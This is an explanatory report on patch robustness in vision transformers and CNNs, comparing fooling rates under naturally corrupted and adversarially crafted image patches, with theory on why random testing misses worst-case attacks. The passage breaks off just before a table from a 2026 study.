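# Natural and adversarial patch corruption in vision transformers: why robustness to random damage does not imply robustness to crafted patches

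## Image patches, attention and two kinds of damage

Patch robustness is an image classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when part of the image changes. The change may be natural, such as sensor noise or snow on the lens, or crafted by someone who has worked out, pixel by pixel, how to alter a small region so that the classifier fails. The distinction matters for vision transformers (ViTs), neural networks that cut an image into small squares, called patches, and combine them using an operation called attention. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found that ViTs withstood natural damage to their patches better than comparable convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older family, but withstood crafted damage worse.

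Most experiments on this question use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard version, also used in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), has 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. An ImageNet classifier assigns a picture 1,000 scores, one for each class, and picks the class with the highest score.

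### From pixels to tokens

The transformer was designed for machine translation and works on sequences of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. To make a sequence, the model cuts the image into squares called image patches. A 224×224 image cut into image patches of 16×16 pixels gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 in total. (In general, an image of H×W pixels and image patches of side P give N = HW/P².) Each image patch holds 16×16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a token, the vector that represents the image patch from then on. A token has 768 entries in the base-sized model and fewer in the smaller ones.

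Attention alone does not account for order, so before the first layer the model adds to each token a learned vector that depends on its position in the grid. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the model has to learn from data which image patches are neighbours. Before the first layer, the model also adds an extra token to the sequence, the class token, whose starting value is the same for every image.

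The 197 tokens then go through a stack of layers, twelve in the base-sized model. In each layer, attention mixes the tokens, and then a small two-layer network transforms each token separately. Both operations add their result to the existing token instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model computes its 1,000 scores from the class token alone. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, point out that this forces attention to carry information from the image patches to the class token. Damage to an image patch can therefore affect the scores only through attention.

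### What attention computes

Attention is a weighted average. The version in use comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much the second contributes to the first. The value is the content that a token contributes.

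To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, its own included, which gives 197 match scores. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query (64 in the base-sized model). Then it applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. These are the attention weights. The update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Written for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

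$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Because of the exponential, modest differences in score become large differences in weight. If all 197 scores are equal, every token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one score exceeds the rest by 5, its weight is 43%, and if it exceeds them by 10, its weight is 99%. The division by √d restrains this somewhat. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which makes training harder. (It can make attacks harder too, since the usual ones depend on gradients.)

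Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, with separate matrices, and merges the results. The base-sized model has twelve heads per layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathered information. In the lowest layers, some heads gathered information from across most of the image, while others gathered it mostly from nearby areas. The distances increased with depth.

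### How a convolutional network differs

A CNN slides small filters over the image instead of exchanging information between tokens across all of it. Each output depends only on the pixels under the filter. The CNN that appears most often in the comparisons is ResNet, designed by He and colleagues. It stacks many layers of mostly 3×3 filters and adds shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. With a 3×3 filter, one pixel affects outputs at most one step away, and each further 3×3 layer extends its influence by another step. ResNet speeds this up by shrinking its internal grid in stages, from 224×224 at the input to 7×7 at the end, so that a late filter covers a large part of the original image. It then averages the 49 remaining positions with equal weight and computes the class scores from the average.

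A damaged region spreads its effect gradually through its neighbours in a CNN, whereas in a ViT it can affect every token in the first layer. Another difference is more directly relevant to attacks. A CNN applies the same trained filters to every image, so its rule for combining neighbouring positions stays fixed even though its internal responses vary. A transformer's query and key matrices are also fixed after training, but it computes its attention weights from each image, so an attacker who changes pixels can also change how much each region counts.

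Five model families recur in the experiments. ViT, in the narrow sense, is the original model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which needed training on 14 million to 300 million images to match or beat the best CNNs. DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues, has the same architecture but a training recipe that needs only ImageNet. Its small version (22 million parameters) and tiny version (5 million) are rough counterparts of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 (the numbers are layer counts), and researchers often compare them in those pairs.

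The other two families combine features of transformers and CNNs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, restricted attention to local windows of 7×7 image patches and shifted the windows from one layer to the next so that information could cross their borders. Swin begins with patches of only 4×4 pixels and merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper, much as a CNN shrinks its grid. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, altered a ResNet step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention. The resulting CNN, ConvNeXt, matched or beat Swin on standard tests.

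"A ConvNet for the 2020s" reports that training ResNet-50 with a recipe close to the one for DeiT and Swin raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, before any change to the network's design. Comparing a ResNet trained with an older recipe to a transformer trained with a newer one therefore measures the effect of training as well as architecture.

### Natural damage

The standard collection of natural damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by running the ImageNet validation images through 15 algorithms:

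- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital effects: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 combinations in all. Most corruptions have an obvious physical cause. For instance, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise can result from bit errors.

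ImageNet-C corrupts the whole picture. To study patches, Gu and colleagues applied its corruptions only to randomly chosen patches among the 196 in an image. This report calls these "naturally corrupted patches", although natural fog would not stop at the edge of a 16×16 square. The procedure takes no account of the model or its predictions, so the image receives the same noise whichever network will classify it. Hendrycks and Dietterich accordingly describe corruption robustness as average-case performance, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance against changes tailored to the classifier.

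### Crafted damage

An adversarial patch is an image region whose pixels are optimised to make a model misclassify the image. The idea predates vision transformers. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a colourful sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana. VGG16, a well-known CNN, classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. Earlier attacks had mostly changed every pixel of an image by amounts too small for a person to notice, but this one visibly replaced a whole region. Brown and colleagues optimised the patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the optimised patch at the same size.

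Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, showed that an adversarial patch can work while covering only about 2% of the image and sitting away from the main object. Their patches measured 42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image. They optimised one patch for each of 14 target classes, kept the pixel values within the valid range, and placed the patches in the corner of 100 images not used in the optimisation. The attacked network, a CNN named Inception v3, stopped predicting the original class in 78.9% of the attempts and predicted the target class in 74.1%.

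They also made patches for a particular image and position. When such a patch was shifted by a single pixel, the network returned to its original answer with high confidence. Attacking a single image is still the harder test of a model, because the attacker can exploit everything about that image. Gu and colleagues used single-image attacks in their comparison because, they say, patches designed to work on any image rarely succeed when they cover just one of a transformer's image patches, about 0.5% of the picture.

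*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) defines the attacker's task as finding a patch that makes the model misclassify a given image. The image's correct label and the patch's size and location are fixed, and the patch's pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can use any colours within the patch, which need not be inconspicuous, but cannot change the pixels outside it. The attack is "white-box": the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it.

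The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard tool. For a patch it works as follows. The attacker fills the region with random noise, runs the picture through the model and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct class falls. The same calculation that serves for training then gives the gradient, which shows for every pixel value in the patch whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves each value a small step α in the harmful direction and puts back any value that has left the permitted range. That last operation is the "projection". In symbols, with p for the patch and L for the loss,

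$$p^{t+1}=\Pi_{[0,1]}\!\left(p^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{p}L)\right)$$

and the attacker repeats the step many times. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that has stuck.) Gu and colleagues used steps of 2/255 and 10,000 repetitions. At that rate a pixel can go from black to white in 128 steps, so the search has ample room to revise its choices.

Mądry and colleagues tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that the method seldom misses a much better solution that gradients could have found. However, they tested faint changes spread across small images rather than patches, and even for those changes the result does not rule out a stronger attack. A failed attack therefore does not prove that a model is robust, although a successful one does prove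 that it is vulnerable to that patch.

A patch's position also has to be defined relative to the transformer's grid, which a CNN does not have. An aligned patch covers exactly one grid cell, so the attacker controls all 768 pixel values that make up one token. If the same 16×16 patch shifts a few pixels sideways and down, it overlaps four cells, and the attacker controls only part of each.

### Counting failures

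Papers on patch attacks report their results in two ways that are easy to confuse. Gu and colleagues use the fooling rate, which is the share of originally correct images that the model gets wrong after they are changed. Lovisotto and colleagues use robust accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A more robust model has a lower fooling rate and a higher robust accuracy.

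Suppose two models face the same attack on the same 1,000 test images. Model A classifies 800 correctly before the attack, and the attack overturns 400 of those. Its fooling rate is 400/800, or 50%, and its robust accuracy is 400/1,000, or 40%. Model B classifies 600 correctly before the attack, which overturns 240 of them. Its fooling rate is 240/600, or 40%, which is better than A's, but its robust accuracy is 360/1,000, or 36%, which is worse. The two metrics rank the models in opposite orders because robust accuracy also counts as errors the images a model misclassified before the attack.

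Gu and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing models of similar accuracy and counting only images that both classify correctly when clean. For a single model, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the fooling rate, provided that images it misclassified when clean still count as wrong. This conversion fails when the fooling rate is measured only on images that both models in a pair classify correctly, so figures from different papers are rarely exactly comparable.

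## The experiment that measured both kinds of damage side by side

Gu and colleagues tested the same four networks, two transformers and two CNNs, against both natural and crafted damage. Their paper first appeared in November 2021 and was published at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in 2022. The experiment addresses whether a network's tolerance of random damage predicts its tolerance of crafted damage, and whether transformers tolerate either kind better than CNNs do. A fair comparison of transformers with CNNs requires networks that differ only in architecture, so Gu and colleagues trained all four themselves.

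### Matching the networks

Many early comparisons were unfair in this sense. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the ways transformers fail, notes that early claims of ViT robustness often came from comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs. Popular models also differ in less obvious ways. DeiT is trained with strong data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images. BiT, a CNN derived from ResNet, uses larger input images. It also uses weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of each filter to a common mean and spread, and group normalisation, which similarly rescales a layer's responses, one group of channels at a time.

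These sound like details, but they have a large effect on patch attacks. In the paper's supplement, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, Gu and colleagues describe training ResNet18 several times on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, and attacking each version with a single patch. The attack fooled the plain network on 35.9% of images. With weight standardisation the figure was 51.3%, with group normalisation 52.6%, and with both 71.1%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.0% and 93.8% throughout. So the fooling rate of one architecture doubled while its ordinary accuracy hardly moved, and the rise of 35 percentage points is larger than either gap between a transformer and its matching CNN in the single-patch results below. (Input size mattered less: the fooling rate was 35.9% at 32 pixels, 42.2% at 48 and 39.2% at 64.)

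Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) found an effect of similar size on ImageNet in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, using a different attack that pastes optimised textures into the image. Under that attack, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy after ordinary CNN training and 52.4% after training with two of DeiT's augmentation techniques. DeiT-small kept 47.7%, so changing only ResNet-50's training recipe reversed which model was more accurate.

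Gu and colleagues therefore trained both ResNets with the DeiT recipe, on the standard ImageNet training images. They left out distillation, an optional part of DeiT's training in which the network also learns from another network's answers. These are the resulting pairs:

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CNN | 25 million | 78.79% |
| DeiT-small | ViT | 22 million | 79.85% |
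| ResNet18 | CNN | 12 million | 69.39% |
| DeiT-tiny | ViT | 5 million | 72.18% |

The larger pair is better matched, since DeiT-tiny has less than half as many parameters as ResNet18 and is almost three points more accurate. The shared training recipe also isn't perfectly neutral, because Touvron and colleagues developed it for transformers. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 was slightly more robust to the texture attack with two of DeiT's augmentation techniques than with all three (52.4% against 48.6%), so a CNN may do a little better with its own recipe.

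### The two tests

For the natural test, Gu and colleagues drew 10,000 ImageNet validation images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. They corrupted some number of randomly chosen patches out of the 196 in each image, using each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn at the highest of the five severities. They then averaged the fooling rate over the images and corruptions. Both networks received the same corrupted images.

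The crafted test used patches made specifically for each network. The attack was a white-box gradient search modelled on that of Karmon and colleagues. It could use any valid colour and ran for up to 10,000 steps. It aligned every patch with the transformer's grid and used the same positions on the ResNets.

The published paper averages each result for crafted patches over 19,600 images. That is 100 times 196, the number of patch positions, which suggests that the attack tried every position on 100 photographs. If so, the effective sample is small, because attacks on the same photograph are not independent. In the worst case, where the attack on a photograph succeeds at every position or at none, the standard error on a fooling rate would be about five percentage points. An error of that size is too small to explain gaps of 24 or 31 points, but it could easily explain differences of two or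 three.

The figures are also averages over patch positions, and an attacker who can choose the position will do better. In the supplement's maps of fooling rate by position, the highest rate is 78% on DeiT-small and 48% on ResNet50, compared with averages of 61.5% and 30.6%.

### One crafted patch against many corrupted ones

The table gives the fooling rates, in per cent, for both tests. Lower is better.

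| Damage | Share of image | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted patches | 16% | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 corrupted patches | 49% | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 corrupted patches | 82% | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 corrupted patches | 100% | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| 1 adversarial patch | 0.5% | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 adversarial patches | 1% | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
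| 3 adversarial patches | 1.5% | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| 4 adversarial patches | 2% | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

Each column compares the two kinds of damage within one network, so this comparison does not depend on how well the pairs match. On DeiT-small, a single crafted patch overturns 61.5% of correct answers, while natural corruption overturns 22.1% when it affects 160 patches and 38.9% when it affects all 196, the entire picture. The gap is smaller on DeiT-tiny, where one crafted patch overturns 63.3% and natural corruption of all 196 patches overturns 55.9%.

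The contrast is weaker for the CNNs. One crafted patch, about 0.5% of the image, fools ResNet50 more often than randomly corrupting 96 patches, about half the image (30.6% against 18.2%), but less often than corrupting 160 (43.4%). It takes two crafted patches to fool ResNet50 or ResNet18 more often than corrupting all 196 does. Even so, a test that randomly corrupted half the image would underestimate how often an attacker could fool ResNet50 with a single patch.

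The transformer, DeiT-small, has a lower fooling rate than ResNet50 in every row of natural damage but a higher one in every row of crafted damage. Someone who chose between the two networks on the natural test alone would pick DeiT-small at every level of corruption, even though a single crafted patch fools it twice as often as ResNet50.

The natural test is still somewhat informative. Within each family, the larger network does better on both tests. ResNet50 is ahead of ResNet18, and DeiT-small is ahead of DeiT-tiny, although the DeiT gap for a single crafted patch is less than two points, which is within the noise. This comparison is rough because the two pairs used different sets of images. It suggests that a natural score might help rank networks of similar design, even though it gives the wrong order here when the designs differ.

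DeiT-small's advantage under natural damage also changes with the amount of damage. Its fooling rate is about half of ResNet50's, or less, for 32, 96 and 160 corrupted patches, but nearly four fifths of it once every patch is corrupted. Corrupting the last 36 clean patches adds 17 points to DeiT-small's fooling rate and only 6 to ResNet50's. This is what one would expect if the transformer were relying on whichever patches remained intact, although the fooling rates alone cannot establish that. (Another possible factor is that a patchwork of clean and corrupted squares has artificial edges, which may trouble a CNN more than uniform corruption does.)

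### Is it the crafting or the covering?

Besides being optimised, an adversarial patch replaces its region completely, whereas fog or blur usually leaves some trace of what was there, even at the highest severity. Part of the patch's harm may therefore come simply from losing that piece of the picture, or from putting garish pixels in its place.

The transfer tests in the supplement serve as a control. Gu and colleagues took patches optimised against one network and tried them on the other three. These patches cover as much of the image and have the same sort of pixels, but they fooled the new network at most 2.2% of the time. Patches optimised for one image and moved to another, with the network unchanged, did little better, at 2.1% on DeiT-small, 3.5% on ResNet50 and 6.4% on DeiT-tiny. Covering a small square with strange colours is therefore nearly harmless, and almost all of the damage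 depends on fitting the pixels to a particular network and a particular image.

With patches of 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, the corresponding rates were 5% to 12% for a change of network and 8% to 22% for a change of image. Patches that large probably cause some of the errors just by covering content.

### Variations on the attack

Gu and colleagues changed the attack in several ways to test whether the difference between transformers and CNNs would persist. It did each time, but its size varied considerably.

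They first enlarged the damaged region from one grid cell to squares of 32×32 pixels (four cells), 112×112 and finally the full 224×224. DeiT remained less vulnerable than ResNet to natural corruption of these larger squares. It also remained more vulnerable to crafted corruption, until the squares were large enough for the attack to succeed on every image for both networks. When the patches were scattered, the attack fooled both kinds of network almost every time once there were more than four, covering more than 2% of the image.

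In a targeted attack, the patch has to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer. Gu and colleagues picked a random target class for each image and optimised a single patch to raise the probability of that class. The attack succeeded on 7.4% of images for ResNet50 and 24.9% for DeiT-small, and on 15.4% for ResNet18 and 32.3% for DeiT-tiny. These rates are much lower than in the main test, but the attack succeeded more than three times as often on DeiT-small as on ResNet50, instead of twice as often.

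Another variant kept the patch nearly invisible. Instead of choosing any colour, the attacker could move each pixel value by no more than 8/255 from the original, about 3% of the full range. (The paper prints the limit as 8/225, evidently a slip.) The supplement gives these fooling rates, in per cent:

| Size of altered square | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
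| 16×16 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 11.2 |
| 32×32 | 20.9 | 38.7 | 26.0 | 46.8 |
| 112×112 | 98.3 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |
| 224×224 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(The main text gives 2.9% for ResNet18 under the smallest attack, where the table has 3.1%. The 2.9% is the table's figure for ResNet50, so it may be a copying error.)

With a single grid cell, the faint attack mostly fails, and the difference between ResNet50 and DeiT-small is too small to mean much. But in the 32×32 row, an unnoticeable change to 2% of the picture fools DeiT-small about as often as the most severe natural corruption of the whole picture (38.7% against 38.9%). The same change harms ResNet50 slightly more than severe corruption of half the picture (20.9% against 18.2%). The attacked pixels are far closer to the original than the corrupted ones are, so the amount of change does not easily explain the harm.

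Gu and colleagues also counted how many steps the unrestricted attack needed to change the network's answer, averaged over successful attacks. It took 65 steps on DeiT-tiny compared with 342 on ResNet18, and 294 on DeiT-small compared with 455 on ResNet50. Attacks on the transformers therefore succeeded in fewer steps as well as more often. Because these averages are far below the limit of 10,000 steps, it seems unlikely that many of the failed attacks would have succeeded with more steps. Probably either no effective patch existed at those positions, or this search method could not find one.

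In the last variant, Gu and colleagues put patches of the same size at random places in the image, to remove the advantage that alignment with the grid gives an attacker against a transformer. The fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, but the transformer was still more vulnerable than the ResNet.

About 14 points of DeiT-small's fooling rate in the main table thus come from alignment. Whether an attacker could exploit it depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. An attacker who edits the image file just before the network receives it can align a patch exactly, but one who puts a sticker on a real object generally can't control where the grid will fall. The 47.9% figure is more relevant to stickers, although they also have to work under changes of angle and lighting, which this experiment did not include.

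### How far the result reaches

The four networks had 5 to 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet. The base-sized ViT has about 86 million parameters, and many later models were also trained on far larger image collections. The main table's result applies to DeiT and its close relatives rather than to all transformers, because in the same paper Swin, which uses local attention windows, resisted a single patch about as well as the CNNs did.

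Larger and newer transformers are also vulnerable to crafted patches. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four base-sized ViTs that they had adapted to decide whether a picture contains a person. Their patches succeeded 40% of the time on one version of the original ViT, 66% on another, 65% on the recent DINOv3, and almost 100% on its predecessor DINO. These rates are not comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, because the task had only two possible answers and the attack was different. The four models share the same basic architecture and differ mainly in how they were trained, and Cools and colleagues conclude that the amount of pre-training data and the method of pre-training strongly affect resistance to patches.

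The main results also rest on a single attack method, which Gu and colleagues chose because it was popular and used without adapting it to attention. The method is still in use. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tested a transformer with a built-in filter against patches of the kind Karmon and colleagues introduced, and the transformer kept 46.3% accuracy under four patches that each covered 1% of the image. The fooling rates that Gu and colleagues report are therefore minimums, and a stronger attack may raise them more for one architecture than for another. This could change the ranking of transformers and CNNs if the attack was poorly suited to one of them. The comparison within a network is much less affected, because a stronger attack would widen the gap between crafted and random damage.

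Gu and colleagues tested natural and crafted damage only separately, but the two can occur together, as when a camera photographs an adversarial sticker in poor light. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) studied the combination by adding natural noise to images that carried adversarial patches from an existing collection. Among ten ImageNet classifiers tested on 5,000 images, those with global attention were more robust than the CNNs, but not robust enough for real-world use. The main table shows the opposite ranking for crafted patches, but Gu and colleagues optimised a new patch for every network, image and position, whereas this study reused existing ones.

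## Why random tests miss the worst case

The CNNs that Gu and colleagues tested have no attention, yet two crafted patches fooled ResNet50 more often than severe corruption of the whole picture did. Part of the gap between random and crafted damage must therefore come from something CNNs and transformers share. Both compute their answer from so many pixel values that a random change and a chosen change of the same size can have very different effects.

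### A linear example

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. It labels the image "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Suppose a picture of a dog has a positive score, and we change each of the 768 numbers in one image patch by a small amount ε, either up or down.

If the ups and downs are random, most of their effects cancel. The typical shift in the score (its standard deviation) is

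$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$$

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Nothing cancels, and the score falls by

$$\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

If all the weights have the same size a, the random shift is about 28εa and the attacker's is 768εa. The attacker's shift is √768, or about 28, times larger, although both changes move every number by exactly ε.

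Random changes almost never match the attacker's result by chance. Suppose the dog's score is 384εa, so the attacker needs only half of the available shift to overturn it. Random signs would need a shift of 14 standard deviations to do the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability of this is at most e⁻⁹⁶, or about 2 in 10⁴².

Spreading the random changes over more of the picture helps surprisingly little, because the shift grows only with the square root of the area. Random signs on all 196 image patches move the score by about 388εa, half of what the attacker gets from one. (The results for DeiT-small have the same order, but ImageNet-C corruptions are not random signs.)

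The ratio of 28 also depends on the weights being equal. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that when each pixel value has its own limit, the gap between random and worst-case changes is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. For 768 weights that point in a random direction, this ratio is about 22. If the classifier uses only one of the 768 pixel values, the ratio is 1 and there is almost no gap.

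This dependence on the weights means that a random test can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Let classifier A give a weight of 4 to 48 of the 768 numbers and ignore the rest, while classifier B gives a weight of 0.5 to all of them. The typical random shift is 27.7ε for A and 13.9ε for B, so B looks twice as robust. But an attacker can move A's score by 192ε and B's by 384ε. (This is arithmetic, and it doesn't show that DeiT and ResNet differ for the same reason.)

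### From the linear example to a real network

For small enough changes, a neural network is approximately linear, with its gradient in place of w. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out how far the comparison with a linear model extends. It measures a change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. To alter the network's answer, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change that does so, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224×224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. The result requires the decision boundary, the surface that separates images assigned to different classes, to be nearly flat close to the image.

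They also studied an intermediate, "semi-random" case that is closer to a patch attack, in which the attacker chooses the best combination of m randomly selected directions. The change needed is about √(d/m) times r. An image patch gives the attacker 768 of the 150,528 pixel values, so √(d/m) is √196, or 14. If a patch behaved like a random set of directions, the patch attacker would need a change 14 times as long as an unrestricted attacker's, but only about 1/28 as long as the random noise needed over the whole image.

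Experiments on real networks matched the formula closely. For VGG-19, a CNN, with m at a hundredth of d, the changes Fawzi and colleagues found were on average 1.04 times as long as predicted. In another test, they allowed only changes made by combining the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. These changes cover about 1/228 of the dimensions, slightly less than one image patch does. A combination too faint to see still changed the network's answer to "pineapple".

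Patch attacks differ from this theory's assumptions in two ways. Random directions spread over the whole image, whereas the 768 values in a patch all sit in one location, which may or may not matter for the answer. The theory also concerns the shortest successful change, while the patch attacker can use any colours and usually goes far beyond the region where the boundary is roughly flat. The factor of √d therefore doesn't predict a fooling rate. However, many small effects can still add up in a direction that the gradient reveals and random draws almost never hit. The attacker also recomputes the gradient after every step, so the network needs to be roughly linear only over the length of a step.

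In the transfer tests, patches optimised for one network hardly ever fooled another. We would expect this if a direction to which the first network is especially sensitive is close to random for the second.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random and crafted changes to whole images. Their gradient attack fooled a ResNet50 on 94.2% of ImageNet pictures. For each successfully attacked picture, they then tried 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack they had found. On 97.5% of these pictures, none of the random changes altered the network's answer.

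They also proved a bound for a perfectly flat boundary. If the shortest successful change has length r, and a tester draws random changes from a ball of radius R around the image, the probability that a draw succeeds is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

where n is the number of values that may change. For the 768 values of one image patch, the bound is below 10⁻⁴⁷ when R is twice r, about one in 13 million when R is five times r, and about 1% when R is ten times r. Larger noise quickly improves the odds in a small region. For a whole ImageNet picture the bound is below 10⁻³²⁸ even at ten times r, so the 2.5% of pictures on which random changes did succeed are far more than a flat boundary allows. Either real boundaries curve enough to matter or the attack had missed the shortest change on those pictures.

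The gap between random and crafted changes also requires a reasonably good classifier. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical images lie almost on the decision boundary, so random noise easily causes errors. Random tests miss the weakness in usable classifiers because these keep a margin between each image and the boundary.

### Direction as well as size

The faint attack on four grid cells harmed DeiT-small about as much as severe natural corruption does, even though severe corruption changes pixel values much more. The damage therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. In the linear example, a fog that adds the same amount c to all 768 numbers shifts the score by c times the sum of the weights. If the positive and negative weights roughly balance, the shift is close to zero even when the fog is thick.

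In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) illustrate the point with a photograph of a rose hip. They altered it in four ways that were equal in size, as measured by the largest change to any pixel value. That maximum was 240/255, nearly the full range. The picture still showed a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of something else.

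An alternative to measuring the largest pixel change is to measure how far a change moves an image towards training images of other classes, relative to its distance from each. The result depends on both the direction of the change and the image. This measure was tested on 150 combinations of corruption type and severity, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet images. No limit on the largest pixel change could exclude changes that turn an image into one of another class without also excluding many ordinary corruptions. A limit on the alternative measure could exclude those changes and keep most of the ordinary corruptions.

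Muthukumar and colleagues call a change "unsafe" when it alters what the picture really shows. An adversarial patch leaves the object recognisable, so it is "safe" in their sense, but it still fools the network. Their work is good evidence that size is a poor measure of a change, but it doesn't show the directions in which a particular network is weak.

### Choosing the position

An attacker can often choose where to put the patch as well. Suppose that a patch at any given position fools the network with a probability of only 2%, and that the 196 positions succeed or fail independently. The probability that at least one of them works is

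$$1-0.98^{196}\approx 0.98$$

Averaging over patch positions would give a fooling rate of 2%, but an attacker who tries every position would succeed on 98% of images.

Independence is an idealisation, since some images are easy to attack at almost any position and others at almost none. If each image failed either at every position or at none, choosing the position would not help the attacker, whose success rate would stay at 2%. Real networks fall between this extreme and full independence. On DeiT-small, the fooling rate at the most vulnerable position was well above the average, and an attacker who picks the best position for each image does at least as well.

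### What a clean random test establishes

Random testing does establish something. Suppose that a tester makes N independent random draws and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of such a clean run would be (1−p)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. After 10,000 clean draws, that is 0.03%. For a camera that meets the same mixture of noise and weather as the test, this is a useful guarantee. (The draws do have to be independent: 10,000 corruptions of one photograph say little about other photographs.)

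But the bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from, and it limits only how common failures are, while an attacker needs just one. An image patch has 768 numbers with 256 possible levels each, so it can take about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ different forms. If the tester had sampled uniformly from these, a failure rate of 0.03% would still leave about 10¹⁸⁴⁶ forms that cause failures. A gradient search doesn't sample patches at random, so its chance of finding one of these forms isn't limited to 0.03%.

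*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) distinguishes probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays the same under random changes from a chosen distribution, from adversarial robustness, which is stability under every change within a limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness as a middle ground between accuracy on clean data and worst-case robustness, since it tolerates a small proportion of harmful changes. This tolerance makes sense when the changes are random. Even then, *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that a finite sample cannot verify that the failure probability is below a threshold, so a practical guarantee needs a confidence level, like the 95% above.

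Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, measured both quantities on the same networks. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The random score is the share of random changes, at the mildest of four noise levels, that left the answer correct. The crafted score is accuracy under projected gradient descent. Every method except ordinary training is a form of adversarial training, which generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

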